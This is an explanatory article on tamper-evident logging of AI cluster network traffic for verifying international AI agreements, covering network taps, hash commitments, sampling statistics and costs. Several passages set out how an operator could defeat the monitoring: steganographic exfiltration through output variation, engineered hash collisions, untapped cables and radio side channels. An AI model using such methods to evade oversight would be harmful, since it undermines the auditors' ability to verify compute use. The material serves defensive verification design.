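# Tamper-evident logging of network activity in AI compute clusters

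## What a tamper-evident log of cluster traffic is and what it is for

A tamper-evident log of cluster traffic is a record of the data entering and leaving a group of AI computers, in a form that exposes any later alteration. The cluster's operator makes claims about its use, for example that the machines served customers of an approved model last March and did not train a new one. An auditor wants to check those claims but is not allowed to read the traffic, which contains customers' messages and the operator's trade secrets. Instead, the auditor receives a long series of short fingerprints, called hashes, which a device on the network cable computes from successive slices of the traffic. During a check, the operator has to produce the slice from which a chosen hash was computed, and recomputing the hash shows whether the slice is genuine.

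Researchers have developed the idea mainly for agreements between rival states that would not trust each other's word or chips, though much of it would also apply to a domestic regulator. The designs date from 2025 and 2026 and are still proposals. None has yet been tested at full scale.

### One request, from the cable to the audit

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working draft, 2026) follows a single request through a complete system of this kind. Suppose a chatbot customer types a question in March. The question travels along an optical fibre into a group of AI servers, where a trained model produces the answer one word or part of a word at a time. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. The pieces of the answer travel back along the same fibre.

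A network tap, a device that copies traffic, sits on that fibre. It copies the question and the answer along with everything else on the line, including administrators' remote sessions, file transfers and other customers' requests. The tap cuts the stream into groups without sorting it, so the customer's exchange may fall within one group or span several. It computes one hash from each group and sends the hashes out.

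The tap sends the hashes over a fibre, and an optical splitter gives the operator and the auditor the same signal. Each records the arrival times on its own clock. The tap sends no timestamps because a dishonest device could hide information in their last digits. The operator recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. It stores that copy and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which pieces of work. For example, an entry might identify the hashes between two given times as covering the file with the answer to a particular request.

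Months later, in September, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and one of them covers part of the customer's exchange. The auditor demands the data behind those hashes, which is called a challenge. The operator brings the original data, along with the settings needed to repeat the computation, into an evaluation environment, an isolated facility on its own premises. Computers there recompute the hashes, reassemble the question and answer from the slices, run the declared model on the question again and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also test the exchange against any rules the parties have agreed. If every check passes, the auditor learns only that the challenged hashes are in order. An operator who cannot produce matching data fails outright. If the repeat run gives a different answer, an investigation follows, because either a false declaration or a technical fault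 could have caused the difference.

### Hashes, commitments and frames

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed size, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated one. For the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

That makes a hash usable as a commitment, a value that a party hands over now so that it can later reveal the data and prove that they have not changed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, builds its verification schemes on such commitments. A good commitment is binding, meaning that the party cannot later reveal different data that match it, and hiding, meaning that the value gives away nothing about the data beforehand.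 A plain hash is binding, but it hides the data only if they are hard to guess. An auditor who suspects that a slice holds one of a thousand standard status messages can hash all thousand and look for a match. Slices full of customers' free text are much safer from this than slices of routine messages between machines.

A digital signature is a value computed from a message with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In Cankaya's design, the auditor receives signed hashes, and the signature ties each hash to the tap's key. The signature does not prove that the tap worked correctly or that the key stayed secret.

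Network traffic travels in frames. Each frame has a header, which holds delivery information such as addresses and sequence numbers, and a payload, which holds the content. A chatbot that streams its answer may send a single word-piece in each message, inside about 200 bytes of packaging, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026). One hash therefore usually covers a set of consecutive frames, called a hashing group. In the paper's design, the hash covers only the payloads.

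North-south traffic passes between the data centre and the outside world, and includes prompts, answers and files. East-west traffic passes between machines inside the building. Its volume is far greater, and it consists largely of the arrays of numbers that AI chips exchange while they compute. The 2026 designs put their taps on north-south links first.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely from the US research organisation RAND, uses "tamper-evident" for features that nobody can disable or undermine discreetly. A tamper-evident device shows traces of tampering but, unlike a tamper-proof one, does not necessarily withstand it. The traces help only if somebody looks for them, so the paper adds random inspections. Cankaya doubts that full protection against a highly capable state will come soon, if ever, and assumes that the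 equipment will have cameras, sensors or guards around it for as long as it runs.

The same distinction applies to the record. An operator can always destroy its stored traffic, but it then cannot meet a challenge on the hashes that the auditor already holds. If the hashes were separate, the auditor could not tell from them alone that one had gone missing on the way, so designers link them into a single structure, such as a Merkle tree, in which the auditor can detect a gap or a substitution.

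### Three questions for an audit

An auditor of a cluster may ask whether the record is complete, whether the operator's claims about it are accurate, and whether the work was permitted. These questions come from Baker and colleagues, who divide the checking of compliance with AI rules into four subgoals. Two of the subgoals concern completeness, because an operator can hide work on a cluster the auditor knows about or in a data centre the auditor has never heard of. A log alone is not enough to answer any of these questions, and it helps with each in a different way.

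The log contributes most directly to completeness. If every link out of the cluster has a tap, the log records a hash of every result sent over those links, and the operator must be able to account for each one. Cankaya's aim is for independent recomputation to explain all, or almost all, of the outgoing traffic, but he asks readers how feasible this is, given how much of that traffic has nothing to do with AI. Cankaya and colleagues say that taps on these north-south links do not directly prevent hidden work, only the removal of its results. A radio transmitter or an untapped cable would bypass the log, so physical monitoring has to rule them out.

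An operator could also hide results inside legitimate traffic by using the slight variation in a model's answers from run to run to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in a cluster of 200,000 chips at full load, an operator who controlled every output could send about 40 megabits of hidden data a second, even if outputs were checked by repeat runs. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out in under three days, and every hash in the log would still be correct. The remedy they suggest is to make the computation exactly repeatable, which is separate from the log.

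A matching hash establishes that certain bytes crossed a certain link at about a certain time, but not which model produced them, so the record may still be inaccurate. An operator could run a forbidden model, record its answers under an approved model's name, and open every commitment honestly. Only replay, running the declared computation again, can expose the substitution. The log fixes the output before the operator knows which output the auditor will choose, which replay alone could not do. Baker and colleagues list this among their defences against fabricated records. A declared computation has to reproduce the values that a tap logged at the time, so a record invented afterwards must match evidence that the operator can no longer change.

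Whether the work was permitted depends on rules set elsewhere. An operator may declare everything truthfully and still break them, for example by openly running a model that lacked a required approval and hoping nobody notices, or by declaring training data that include prohibited biological sequences. The log supplies authentic material to test against those rules, and the test can be run later. Cankaya emphasizes that an operator who could fool today's screening software would also have to fool whatever software the auditor uses on the same records in later years. This advantage lasts only as long as the operator keeps the original data.

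Writing good rules is a separate, unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on the number of training operations, however well verified, may fail to track the danger it was meant to address. Cankaya, Kryś and their co-authors exclude both the choice of rules and the search for hidden data centres from their design.

These gaps matter more than their number suggests. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheating operator will go wherever detection is least likely, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detection for the weakest subgoal. Even excellent logs on every declared cluster therefore do little against a state that can build an undeclared one.

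### Two parties with reasons to cheat

Unlike most record-keeping, the designs here do not rely on the honesty of either the operator who keeps the record or the auditor who inspects it. In Cankaya's worst case, the operator and the auditor are rival governments, each acting together with all its domestic companies and each with the best offensive cyber capabilities in the world.

The operator wants to break the agreed rules without being detected. Cankaya considers the hardest breach to detect to be the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, because the model, the machines and the traffic pattern all look normal. He argues that a system good enough to detect this would also detect forbidden models and secret training runs. He notes that this holds only if the auditor uses repeat computation to explain the traffic.

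The auditor may want to steal the operator's secrets. The most valuable are the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Program code, training data and customers' messages are also worth stealing. Harack and colleagues describe a general tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness a state needs to show compliance seems to make it less safe. Baker and colleagues add that unrestrained verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever does the verifying.

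Hashing eases the tradeoff by letting traffic be recorded first and read later. The auditor can hold evidence about all the traffic while an isolated facility opens a tiny part of it. But the auditor must then rely on a device inside the operator's building, on a cable that carries the secrets at stake. This is why the fibre in the story of the March request is split. If the tap tried to send out stolen data, the operator would receive a copy of that data.

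The operator, by contrast, may be tempted to disable the tap. The auditor expects a steady flow of hashes and would notice if it stopped. To avoid detection, the operator would have to make the tap emit false hashes and then, perhaps years later, produce data that match them and are consistent with a rerun of the computation.

### Cheats who must not be caught

How strong does all this have to be? If the aim were to make every hidden computation physically impossible, the honest answer might be that no system can do it. Cankaya sets a lower bar, with a model that he takes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell and their paper *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but only if it is unlikely to be caught. In Cankaya's summary, deterrence works when the chance of detection times the cost of exposure exceeds the expected gain:

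$$p \times C > G$$

If a state would lose fifty times as much from exposure as it hopes to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 2 per cent is enough to deter it. The risk also grows over time. If the chance of detection is one in ten each month, and the months are independent, the state has about an 8 per cent chance of remaining hidden for two years. Defenders of computer systems are usually at a disadvantage, since they must stop every attack while the attacker needs only one success. When the attacker has to stay hidden, the disadvantage shifts to the attacker, because a single detection exposes it.

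This is why random sampling is worth doing at all. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the records is false and the auditor challenges $k$ of them at random. The chance that at least one false record is among them is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, one record in a thousand is false, and an auditor who makes 3,200 challenges has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. This probability does not depend on the total size of the log, so a cluster with a hundred times the traffic needs no more challenges to detect the same fraction of false records with the same probability.

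The chance of discovery depends on the fraction of records that are false. If only one record in a billion were false, the same 3,200 challenges would have about a three-in-a-million chance of finding it. The formula also holds only if the check recognises every false record it draws. Sampling is therefore a defence against sustained cheating, but a poor one against a single small act. It suits the scope that Baker and colleagues chose, AI work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, but is much less suitable for enforcing a rule that would be disastrous to break even once.

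The model has other weaknesses, and Cankaya raises two of them. The first is that an attacker can build a replica of the whole installation, practise in secret, and then use only methods that have proved reliable. He replies that the attack must still get through every layer of defence at once, every time. The second is deniability, since a mismatched hash does not prove fraud and could also result from a cosmic ray flipping a bit. If a cheater who is caught can plausibly blame a malfunction, exposure does less damage and the threat of it deters less. But if an auditor treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The model also does not apply to a state that has already decided to leave the agreement, because that state no longer fears exposure.

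### From sampled data to a hash of everything

Earlier proposals, such as Yonadav Shavit's in 2023, had AI chips log their own activity. This requires trusting the chip, but its maker may be in a country that some parties don't trust, and its security features may have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Replacing the millions of chips already installed would also take years. Two reports from July 2025 therefore seriously considered separate devices on the network.

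Baker and colleagues proposed network taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside chip features, power sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The taps would sit close to the chips and log random samples of the traffic itself. They would sample at the point of capture because a single busy tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Baker and colleagues called it an unsolved problem to show from such samples that a cluster had run only the declared program.

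Harack and colleagues proposed dividing the work differently. Network hardware would keep the full text for the operator and stream commitments about it to the auditor, and a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected would later run the checks. They thought separate verification devices of this general kind might take as little as several months of focused work to build and deploy, but said the difficulty, cost and timing of this particular scheme needed further research.

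When a tap stores only a random sample of the traffic, nobody can inspect the rest later. Hashing all the traffic lets the auditor choose the sample afterwards, using whatever it has learned since. The operator must then keep the original data, or be able to regenerate them exactly, for as long as the auditor may challenge the record.

In June 2026 Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues turned the idea into a specification for a device at the boundary of the data centre that hashes all north-south traffic and removes hidden signals from headers and timing. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's own draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, places such taps in a full system that covers every step from tapping the cable to reaching a verdict. He wants the whole retrofit to cost less than 10%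 as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He published the draft partly to get criticism from experts.

All four works are written for agreements that states might one day make. Cankaya, Kryś and their colleagues cite existing binding rules, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, as laws on acceptable use, transparency and testing, but they present the log as preparation for possible treaties. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

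Cankaya and colleagues write that their set-up still needs empirical validation. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre runs at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya considers hashing at full line speed mostly solved in research but knows of no commercial product that does it for this purpose.

Capturing network traffic is common. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to tap, timestamp and store its network traffic, under European financial rules that require timestamped evidence. About 100 US telecommunications providers have probes for court-ordered interception. A US government memorandum required civilian agencies at its highest logging tier to keep full captures for 72 hours, until a risk-based policy replaced it in May 2026. Cankaya cites these cases as a foundation for AI monitoring,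 but warns that the technology needs adjustment before it can work against a hostile state.

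## Choosing what to record and where

A cluster's servers already keep records of their own work. The job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, records which job ran where and for how long. A cluster that runs AI agents may also keep an event log of each agent's actions. These records take little extra work to collect, and they include facts that can only be inferred from network traffic, such as who ordered a job. But the operator administers the machines that write them, so it can start a job without going through the scheduler, switch logging off for an hour or edit the file afterwards.

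An auditor could supply the logging software, but this gives only limited assurance. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tried to tell training from inference by counting the data that passed between two servers. Training runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, while generating text, images or video took less than 1 megabyte a second once the model had loaded. In their protocol, the operator installs the auditor's counting program, then attests that it covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered its figures. In the weakest version, the auditor has to take the operator's word for this. In a stronger one, security hardware in the server backs the attestation cryptographically, and the auditor has to trust that hardware. Even an accurate counter leaves a lot out. Theirs took a reading every 15 seconds and recorded the volume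 of data but not its contents.

### Logging in the chip or its network card

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting a small auditable processor in or beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that shows traces of tampering. The processor could keep a log for later audits or check automatically whether rules are being followed. Whoever designs the hardware and approves its updates would then control the record, rather than the operator.

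What such a processor can miss depends on where it sits. A processor inside the chip reads signals that an attacker can hardly modify, but only the chip's maker can put it there. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier work. A processor in a spare server slot could be ready sooner and read the chip's memory from outside, but a sophisticated operator might feed it false readings because the data pass through several other components first. Changing the firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, would be quicker still, though auditors may struggle to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does.

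In Shavit's 2023 proposal, chips would occasionally log a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The log would omit any weights that were in memory only between two snapshots. This matters little for a training run lasting months, but a short job could go entirely unrecorded.

Petrie and Aarne also see promise in modifying the network card, which a chip uses to exchange data with other servers. A processor on the card would sit directly in the path of the data, so the auditor would not need to trust the chip's inner workings, and a company other than the chip's maker might be able to build the processor. A record made there would mostly cover network traffic, so the device that writes it could equally be placed outside the server.

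### What a tap sees at each level

A network tap is separate hardware, so the operator cannot switch it off or rewrite its output from the servers it monitors. In Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026), the auditor controls the taps and the operator watches everything they send. Both sides still need a way to trust the device. The tap misses anything that does not cross its cable, including whatever a chip computes without communicating.

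The traffic a cable carries depends on which level of the cluster it connects. AI chips sit in servers, servers in racks, and racks in pods, which are blocks of machines with a shared internal network. North-south traffic has to pass through every level on its way out. East-west traffic can stay within the lower levels. For example, two chips in the same rack may exchange data for months without any of it reaching the cables between racks. A tap therefore captures traffic that reaches its level and misses traffic that stays below it.

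The table is based on Cankaya's note. Checkpoints are saved copies of a model in training, activations are the intermediate results of a computation, and gradients are the corrections by which a model learns. Each cost is a share of the data centre's total cost.

| Tap point | What the traffic shows | What can pass unseen | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre edge | Prompts, outputs, administrators' commands, training scripts | Work inside the building, until someone sends in instructions or takes out results | Under 0.01% |
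| Storage network | Datasets read, models loaded, checkpoints saved | Extra use of a model already in memory | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between pods | Gradients that pods share during large training runs | Any job that fits in one pod | About 0.2%, sampled |
| Links between accelerators inside a pod | Activations, gradients and other intermediate results | Traffic within a rack or server | Up to 1.5%, sampled |

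The edge is an attractive place to record traffic because outside users' instructions and results have to pass through it. Cankaya argues that if an auditor could capture and account for every bit there, no other taps would be necessary. Cankaya and colleagues put their device between the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic and the network that distributes it to the machines. They add that taps could also go anywhere else between the edge router and the computers. For example, a tap on each pod's outside connection would capture much the same traffic as one at the edge, and the auditor would also know which pod had handled it.

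The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists several specific claims that tapped traffic could support: that only approved models serve customers, that nobody uses them for forbidden purposes, that no unreported training takes place even within a single rack, and that safety tests run on the real model rather than a decoy. An edge tap can support the claim about training only indirectly, by leaving no outgoing traffic unexplained. If some of that traffic cannot be explained, taps further in provide a second check. For instance, a storage tap would expose an operator who loaded an undeclared model, but not one who secretly gave extra work to a declared model.

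Taps between pods are becoming less useful as pods grow. Some of Google's pods contain more than 9,000 accelerators, enough to complete a frontier training run without any of its traffic crossing a tap at the pod's boundary. Nvidia's current racks connect 72 chips by copper cable, and it has announced a version with 576. Cankaya thinks one of those racks could train what counted as a frontier model in April 2026. He expects this trend to make taps at the edge and on storage more important.

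Baker and colleagues considered recording at an even lower level, on the connections between a chip and its own memory or its immediate neighbours, and judged it very difficult. Those connections carry terabytes per second, compared with about 100 gigabytes per second between servers, and their specifications are less open.

### Splitting light and forwarding signals

On optical fibre, a tap can be a passive splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre that diverts part of the light to a second receiver. It adds no delay and cannot alter the traffic, but it dims the original signal. Engineers measure the loss in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels leave a tenth of the power. A splitter that passes on a fraction $x$ of the light costs the link

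$$-10\log_{10}x \text{ decibels}$$

If an optical tap passes 90 per cent of the light to its destination, the theoretical loss is 0.46 decibels. Imperfect glass and joints increase the loss. Precision Optical Technologies' *Test Access Point Datasheet 5.0* (2023) lists 0.8 decibels for such a tap and 3.7 for one that splits the light evenly. A loss of 3.7 decibels is too much for a common type of 400-gigabit link, whose total loss limit can be as low as 2.7 decibels if its connectors reflect too much light.

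A tap on such a link can therefore take only 5 or 10 per cent of the light, which leaves its receiver with a faint signal. Cankaya's note finds that sensitive receivers can probably read this signal at 400 gigabits a second, but links at 1.6 terabits will probably need an amplifier. Meta's measurements of its data centres show a long tail of links that are already weak, and Cankaya infers from them that losing another half a decibel would measurably raise the failure rate across a large fleet. This favours taking 5 per cent, although the tap's receiver then gets an even fainter signal.

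Whether a link can work with a splitter also depends on the type of fibre. Single-mode fibre, which has a narrow core and costs more to equip, works with splitters, but the cheaper multimode fibre on many short links barely does, and no suitable amplifier exists for its wavelength. To add splitters to multimode links, an operator might have to replace the transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back. Industry is moving to single-mode fibre anyway, which should ease the problem over time.

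An active tap, by contrast, receives the whole signal, reads it and sends it on. This allows it to even out the timing of messages and clean up their headers, where an operator could otherwise hide information. It also adds a short delay. Nobody would notice the delay at the edge, since a language model takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. Between accelerators, which wait for one another's results, it could slow the whole computation, so Cankaya prefers passive taps there. If an active tap breaks, the link also fails. He estimates that a busy pod might earn $100,000 a day, so the tap would need to be at least as reliable as the network around it.

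Copper is now harder to tap than fibre. *Towards the Forensic Identification and Investigation of Cloud Hosted Servers* (2015) describes modified cables that could passively tap copper Ethernet at 10 or 100 megabits a second. But copper links in new AI racks run at 224 gigabits a second, and the signal may lose up to 45 decibels, which leaves about one part in 30,000 of its power. To reconstruct the data, a tap would need the same heavy processing as the intended receiver.

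Cankaya sees two ways to copy the traffic, both of which need a chip manufacturer's help. The maker of the switch chips could add an output that copies traffic from inside the chip, where the data are already in clean digital form. This would not slow the link, but it would require custom silicon. Alternatively, the makers of retimers, small chips that refresh a signal partway along a cable, could add a similar output to their chips. Current retimers each delay the signal by about 60 nanoseconds, which is significant at this level of the network. He expects either option to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

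### What the taps would cost

Cankaya's estimates of April 2026 cover materials only and exclude the cameras, guards and other physical protection that the taps need. For the edge, he starts from a pod of 256 Nvidia chips that answers chatbot requests at full capacity. At speeds that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published, the pod would produce 385,000 word-pieces a second, each in a message of about 250 bytes:

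$$385{,}000 \times 250 \text{ bytes} \approx 96 \text{ megabytes} \approx 0.77 \text{ gigabits per second}$$

A data centre with 200,000 chips holds just under 800 such pods, which together would send about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya had no data on real edge traffic, which includes much besides chatbot answers, so he multiplied this figure by 100, to 60 terabits a second. Recording that much traffic would take about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture) at $5,000 each and about 300 transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, an xAI data centre built from pods of this type, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01 per cent to the cost. If real traffic were ten times higher than Cankaya assumed, they would still add only about 0.1 per cent.

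The east-west links between a single pod and its neighbours can carry about 205 terabits a second, over 300 times the chatbot traffic at the edge of the entire data centre. That is too much to store, so Cankaya proposes a splitter on each of the pod's 256 fibres and an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen copy at a time to a recorder. Recording 0.01 per cent of the traffic would produce about 20 gigabits a second, which one FPGA could process. He estimates that the parts would cost about $25,000 a pod, or 0.2 per cent of the pod's price of roughly $12 million. Further down the network, the estimate rises to as much as 1.5 per cent, depending on the level. Much of the increase comes from transceivers, which cost about 1 per cent to replace in a finished data centre but 0.1 per cent if the builder orders suitable ones from the start.

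Storage traffic falls between these extremes because it comes in bursts. DeepSeek's documentation shows peaks of about 40 gigabytes a second and an average of 3. Hashing all of this traffic looks affordable if several pods share recording equipment and the operator avoids saturating every storage link at once. At Cankaya's prices, the parts cost $35,000 to $60,000 a pod, plus about $40,000 if the fibre is the wrong type.

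Bench tests support part of this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean (2025) and the engineering firm Amodo Design (2026) have both built prototypes with physical taps. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of the equipment that would sit behind a tap on a 400-gigabit link. An ordinary server kept up with frames of realistic size, but putting a server on every link would take up a lot of space. Amodo thinks this is unlikely to be acceptable for an agreement covering more than 10,000 links, and expects that such an agreement would need FPGAs or custom chips, which it has not yet tested. Cankaya's prices assume FPGAs, so they depend on published performance figures for a device that has not yet been built or tested.

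The supply of optical switches may be a tighter limit than price. Cankaya estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 15 million Nvidia H100s, which would fill about 58,600 pods of this size. Each pod would need an optical switch, but the industry produced only about 10,000 in 2023. He suggests starting at the edge, adding storage within months or a year, and waiting to cover the links between accelerators until switch production catches up.

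### Why a sample taken at the cable is weaker evidence

In Cankaya's system overview, the auditor draws random samples from records that the parties have already fixed. The optical switch between pods instead draws its sample before anything is fixed, and the rest of the traffic is not recorded.

Recording a random one in 10,000 transfers is as likely to catch a cheat on a first check as recording every transfer and having an auditor challenge a random one in 10,000. Under either method, a forbidden job with 100 transfers would escape detection about 99% of the time, and a job with 30,000 transfers would escape about 5% of the time.

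The methods differ in what they let the auditor investigate later. If a whistle-blower says that something happened on the night of 4 March, an auditor with a hash of every transfer can challenge everything from that night, while one with a record of one in 10,000 can examine only a handful of fragments. A complete record also contains the hashes of any undeclared job, which match nothing in the manifest, whereas a sampled record may miss the job entirely.

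Keeping the data is also difficult because the operator cannot store all its east-west traffic, and repeating a computation may not reproduce the traffic exactly enough to match a hash. Cankaya therefore suggests that the taps might store the sampled data. The taps would then hold some of the operator's secrets, which hashing was supposed to prevent.

Sampling nonetheless works well against large training runs. Pods that train a model together exchange gradients far more than 30,000 times over weeks or months. Each captured piece is also informative, because a gradient reflects a whole batch of training data and is effectively unique. If the operator has labelled each transfer with its job and training step, the auditor can rerun part of the declared training and check whether the numbers match. Sampling is a deterrent only if the operator cannot predict which fibre the switch will select.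 Baker and colleagues add that the auditor must verify that no significant amount of data bypasses the tapped fibres.

### Taps as evidence in financial markets

The best working precedent comes from finance. Deutsche Börse uses FPGA taps from Metamako and Arista Networks to record traffic from traders who place their computers close to the exchange's to save time. Rules such as the European Union's MiFID II and the United States' Regulation NMS have created a market for such equipment. One competing model timestamps traffic to within 100 picoseconds and can store 60 terabytes on board.

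Cankaya points out that traders have reasons to hide what they do and that regulators want complete records for this reason, and concludes that taps operated by mutually distrustful parties already exist. The example of Deutsche Börse shows only that lossless capture is reliable enough for a regulated market to depend on every day. Deutsche Börse runs both the trading network and the taps, and the traders it records are its customers, whereas in an AI cluster the party under suspicion runs the network. The exchange can also keep the traffic itself, while an AI auditor may receive only hashes. Cankaya does not cite a dispute that such a record settled.

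The Infodas SDoT, a German network card for classified systems, may be a better comparison for resistance to a hostile state. Its FPGA receives its final configuration in a secure facility after manufacture, to defend against hidden circuits, and the card is approved for German, EU and NATO networks classified up to secret.

### The monitored perimeter

All of this works only if no unrecorded link leaves the perimeter, the boundary around the machines being monitored. This condition is fairly easy to state and check at the edge of a data centre, because only a few fibre connections leave the building. Around a pod, the auditor has to account for every cable, including those of the separate management network that administrators use to control the machines. Cankaya recommends keeping networks for different purposes physically apart, because the position of a wire is stronger evidence than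 the address on a message. Several taps along the same path can also reveal traffic that has taken an unexpected route.

Data can leave without a cable, but only slowly. The memory of an ordinary computer gives off faint radio signals, which researchers have used in the laboratory to send about 1,000 bits a second over three metres. Cankaya compares this rate with the minimum of 1.6 million bits a second that an operator would need to smuggle out a thousandth of the output of a 100,000-chip cluster. Radio jamming would weaken the channel further. An overlooked 400-gigabit fibre could carry more than 100,000 times what the operator needs, so inspectors should look first for undeclared cables and transmitters.

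Even if the perimeter is sealed, hidden signals could still pass through the tapped links at the edge. Cankaya guesses that strict rules on the format and frequency of messages could limit these signals to around 100 bits a second. This can be right only if replay reproduces the models' answers exactly, since variation between runs could otherwise carry megabits. He considers the true figure the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge are enough or more are needed further inside the cluster.

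## Turning traffic into commitments

To turn the bits copied by a network tap into commitments, the designers have to decide which bytes go into each hash, how many frames each hash covers and which hash function to use. When challenged months later, the operator will have to produce exactly the same bytes. A single incorrect bit will make it fail the challenge, even if it has done nothing wrong.

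### Frames, payloads or whole messages

The simplest tap hashes everything on the wire. It is easy to inspect because it doesn't need to recognise any network format. But the operator would have to keep all of that traffic, including the headers, and according to Cankaya's note on taps, organisations seldom store headers for long. Headers often contain random values that software generates for each connection, and if the operator loses one of them, nobody can recompute the hash. Storing the headers would solve this, but Cankaya estimates that it would roughly triple the data the auditor has to keep.

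Cankaya and colleagues therefore hash only the payloads. A payload hash is also the same whether their gateway cleans the headers before or after hashing. The device needs extra circuits to find where each header ends, which Cankaya expects to take 5 to 10 per cent of the logic on a mid-range FPGA at 400 gigabits a second. Amodo Design measured almost no difference in speed between hashing whole frames and hashing payloads, even with the smallest frames. However, a payload hash does not show where the data went. An answer would have the same hash whether it was sent to a customer or to an undeclared server, so an auditor who cares about destinations needs a separate record of addresses.

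Payload hashes still depend on how the network split each message into frames. If a frame is lost and the sender repeats it, the tap may record the same bytes twice or in a different order. An operator who stores the payloads exactly as they crossed the link can ignore this, but it becomes a problem if the operator saves space by storing only the text of an answer and reconstructing the rest of the traffic later. Cankaya lists as an open question whether network traffic can be reproduced reliably enough for this, though he finds early simulations promising.

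A tap could avoid the problem by reassembling each message and hashing the whole. The operator would then need to keep only the message, but the tap would have to follow every connection, hold the pieces until the last one arrived and recognise where the message ended. The gateway of Cankaya and colleagues already needs about 200 bytes of memory per connection to clean headers, and reassembly would also require memory for the contents of every unfinished message. Cankaya does not know whether designers could build a tap that also decrypts web traffic and interprets web requests in hardware that runs no software and has a formal proof of correctness. The extra complexity is a serious drawback because both sides have to trust the tap.

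Reassembly can also wait until the audit. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed without named authors, includes a check that a message arrived complete and unaltered, regardless of packet order. It uses simulated data and no tap hardware, so it is evidence only that the logic can work.

### How many frames to cover with one hash

Cankaya and colleagues use a hashing group of 150 frames as an example. Suppose each frame carries one token (a word or part of a word that a language model produces), one answer has 120 tokens, and the next has 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash begins with the remaining 40. If the auditor challenges the first hash, the operator has to bring both prompts and both answers to the evaluation environment, along with a note of which tokens belong in the group.

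Small groups of frames take little computation to check but produce many hashes. The paper's example cluster has 100,000 chips and sends 200 million tokens a second. With a 32-byte hash for every token, the tap would produce 6.4 gigabytes of hashes a second, or 16 per cent of the volume of the traffic. Groups of 100 frames would reduce this to 64 megabytes a second. A single hash for a month's traffic would take almost no space, but checking it would mean repeating a month of computation.

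Large groups are also more fragile. If the operator cannot reproduce a fraction $q$ of its frames, and the faults are independent, the chance that a group of $n$ frames fails is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With one bad frame in 100,000, about 0.15 per cent of 150-frame groups would fail, compared with 63 per cent of 100,000-frame groups. With the larger groups, an auditor could hardly tell a dishonest operator from a careless one. If each group closes after a fixed number of frames, a single frame missing from the operator's copy also makes every later group start in the wrong place. An operator who recomputes the hashes as they arrive will notice the error within one group and can correct the count.

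Hashing in two stages gives some of the benefits of both sizes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way to audit the fine-tuning of proprietary models. For speed, its method cuts each large array of numbers into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the AI chips, and then hashes the list of chunk hashes into one final value. The same structure would suit a tap on a storage network, where a single model file can reach a terabyte. The auditor would hold one hash for the file, and the operator could open one chunk by producing it and the hashes of all the others.

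### How long a hash has to be

Two different inputs can have the same hash by accident. For a function with $N$ possible outputs, Amodo estimates the number of hashes before the first such collision as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi N}{2}}$$

With 64-bit hashes, the first collision is expected after about 5.4 billion frames. A 400-gigabit link full of the smallest Ethernet frames carries 595 million frames a second, so it would reach that number in about nine seconds. With 128-bit hashes, the first collision would take about 1,200 years. Amodo therefore treats 128 bits as the minimum.

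That is long enough to rule out accidental matches, but a cheating operator could search for one deliberately. It could write a permitted message and a forbidden one, vary a meaningless field in each, and compute hashes until a version of one had the same hash as a version of the other. It would then send the forbidden message and, if challenged, produce the permitted one. Cankaya and colleagues use 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed of a Bitcoin-mining chip, as an upper limit for one attacker's chip. At that speed, the formula's 2.3 × 10¹⁹ attempts for a 128-bit hash would take about 32 hours. They expect hashing messages of realistic length to be 10 to 100 times slower, so a single chip might need between two weeks and four and a half months, but a state could afford far more than one.

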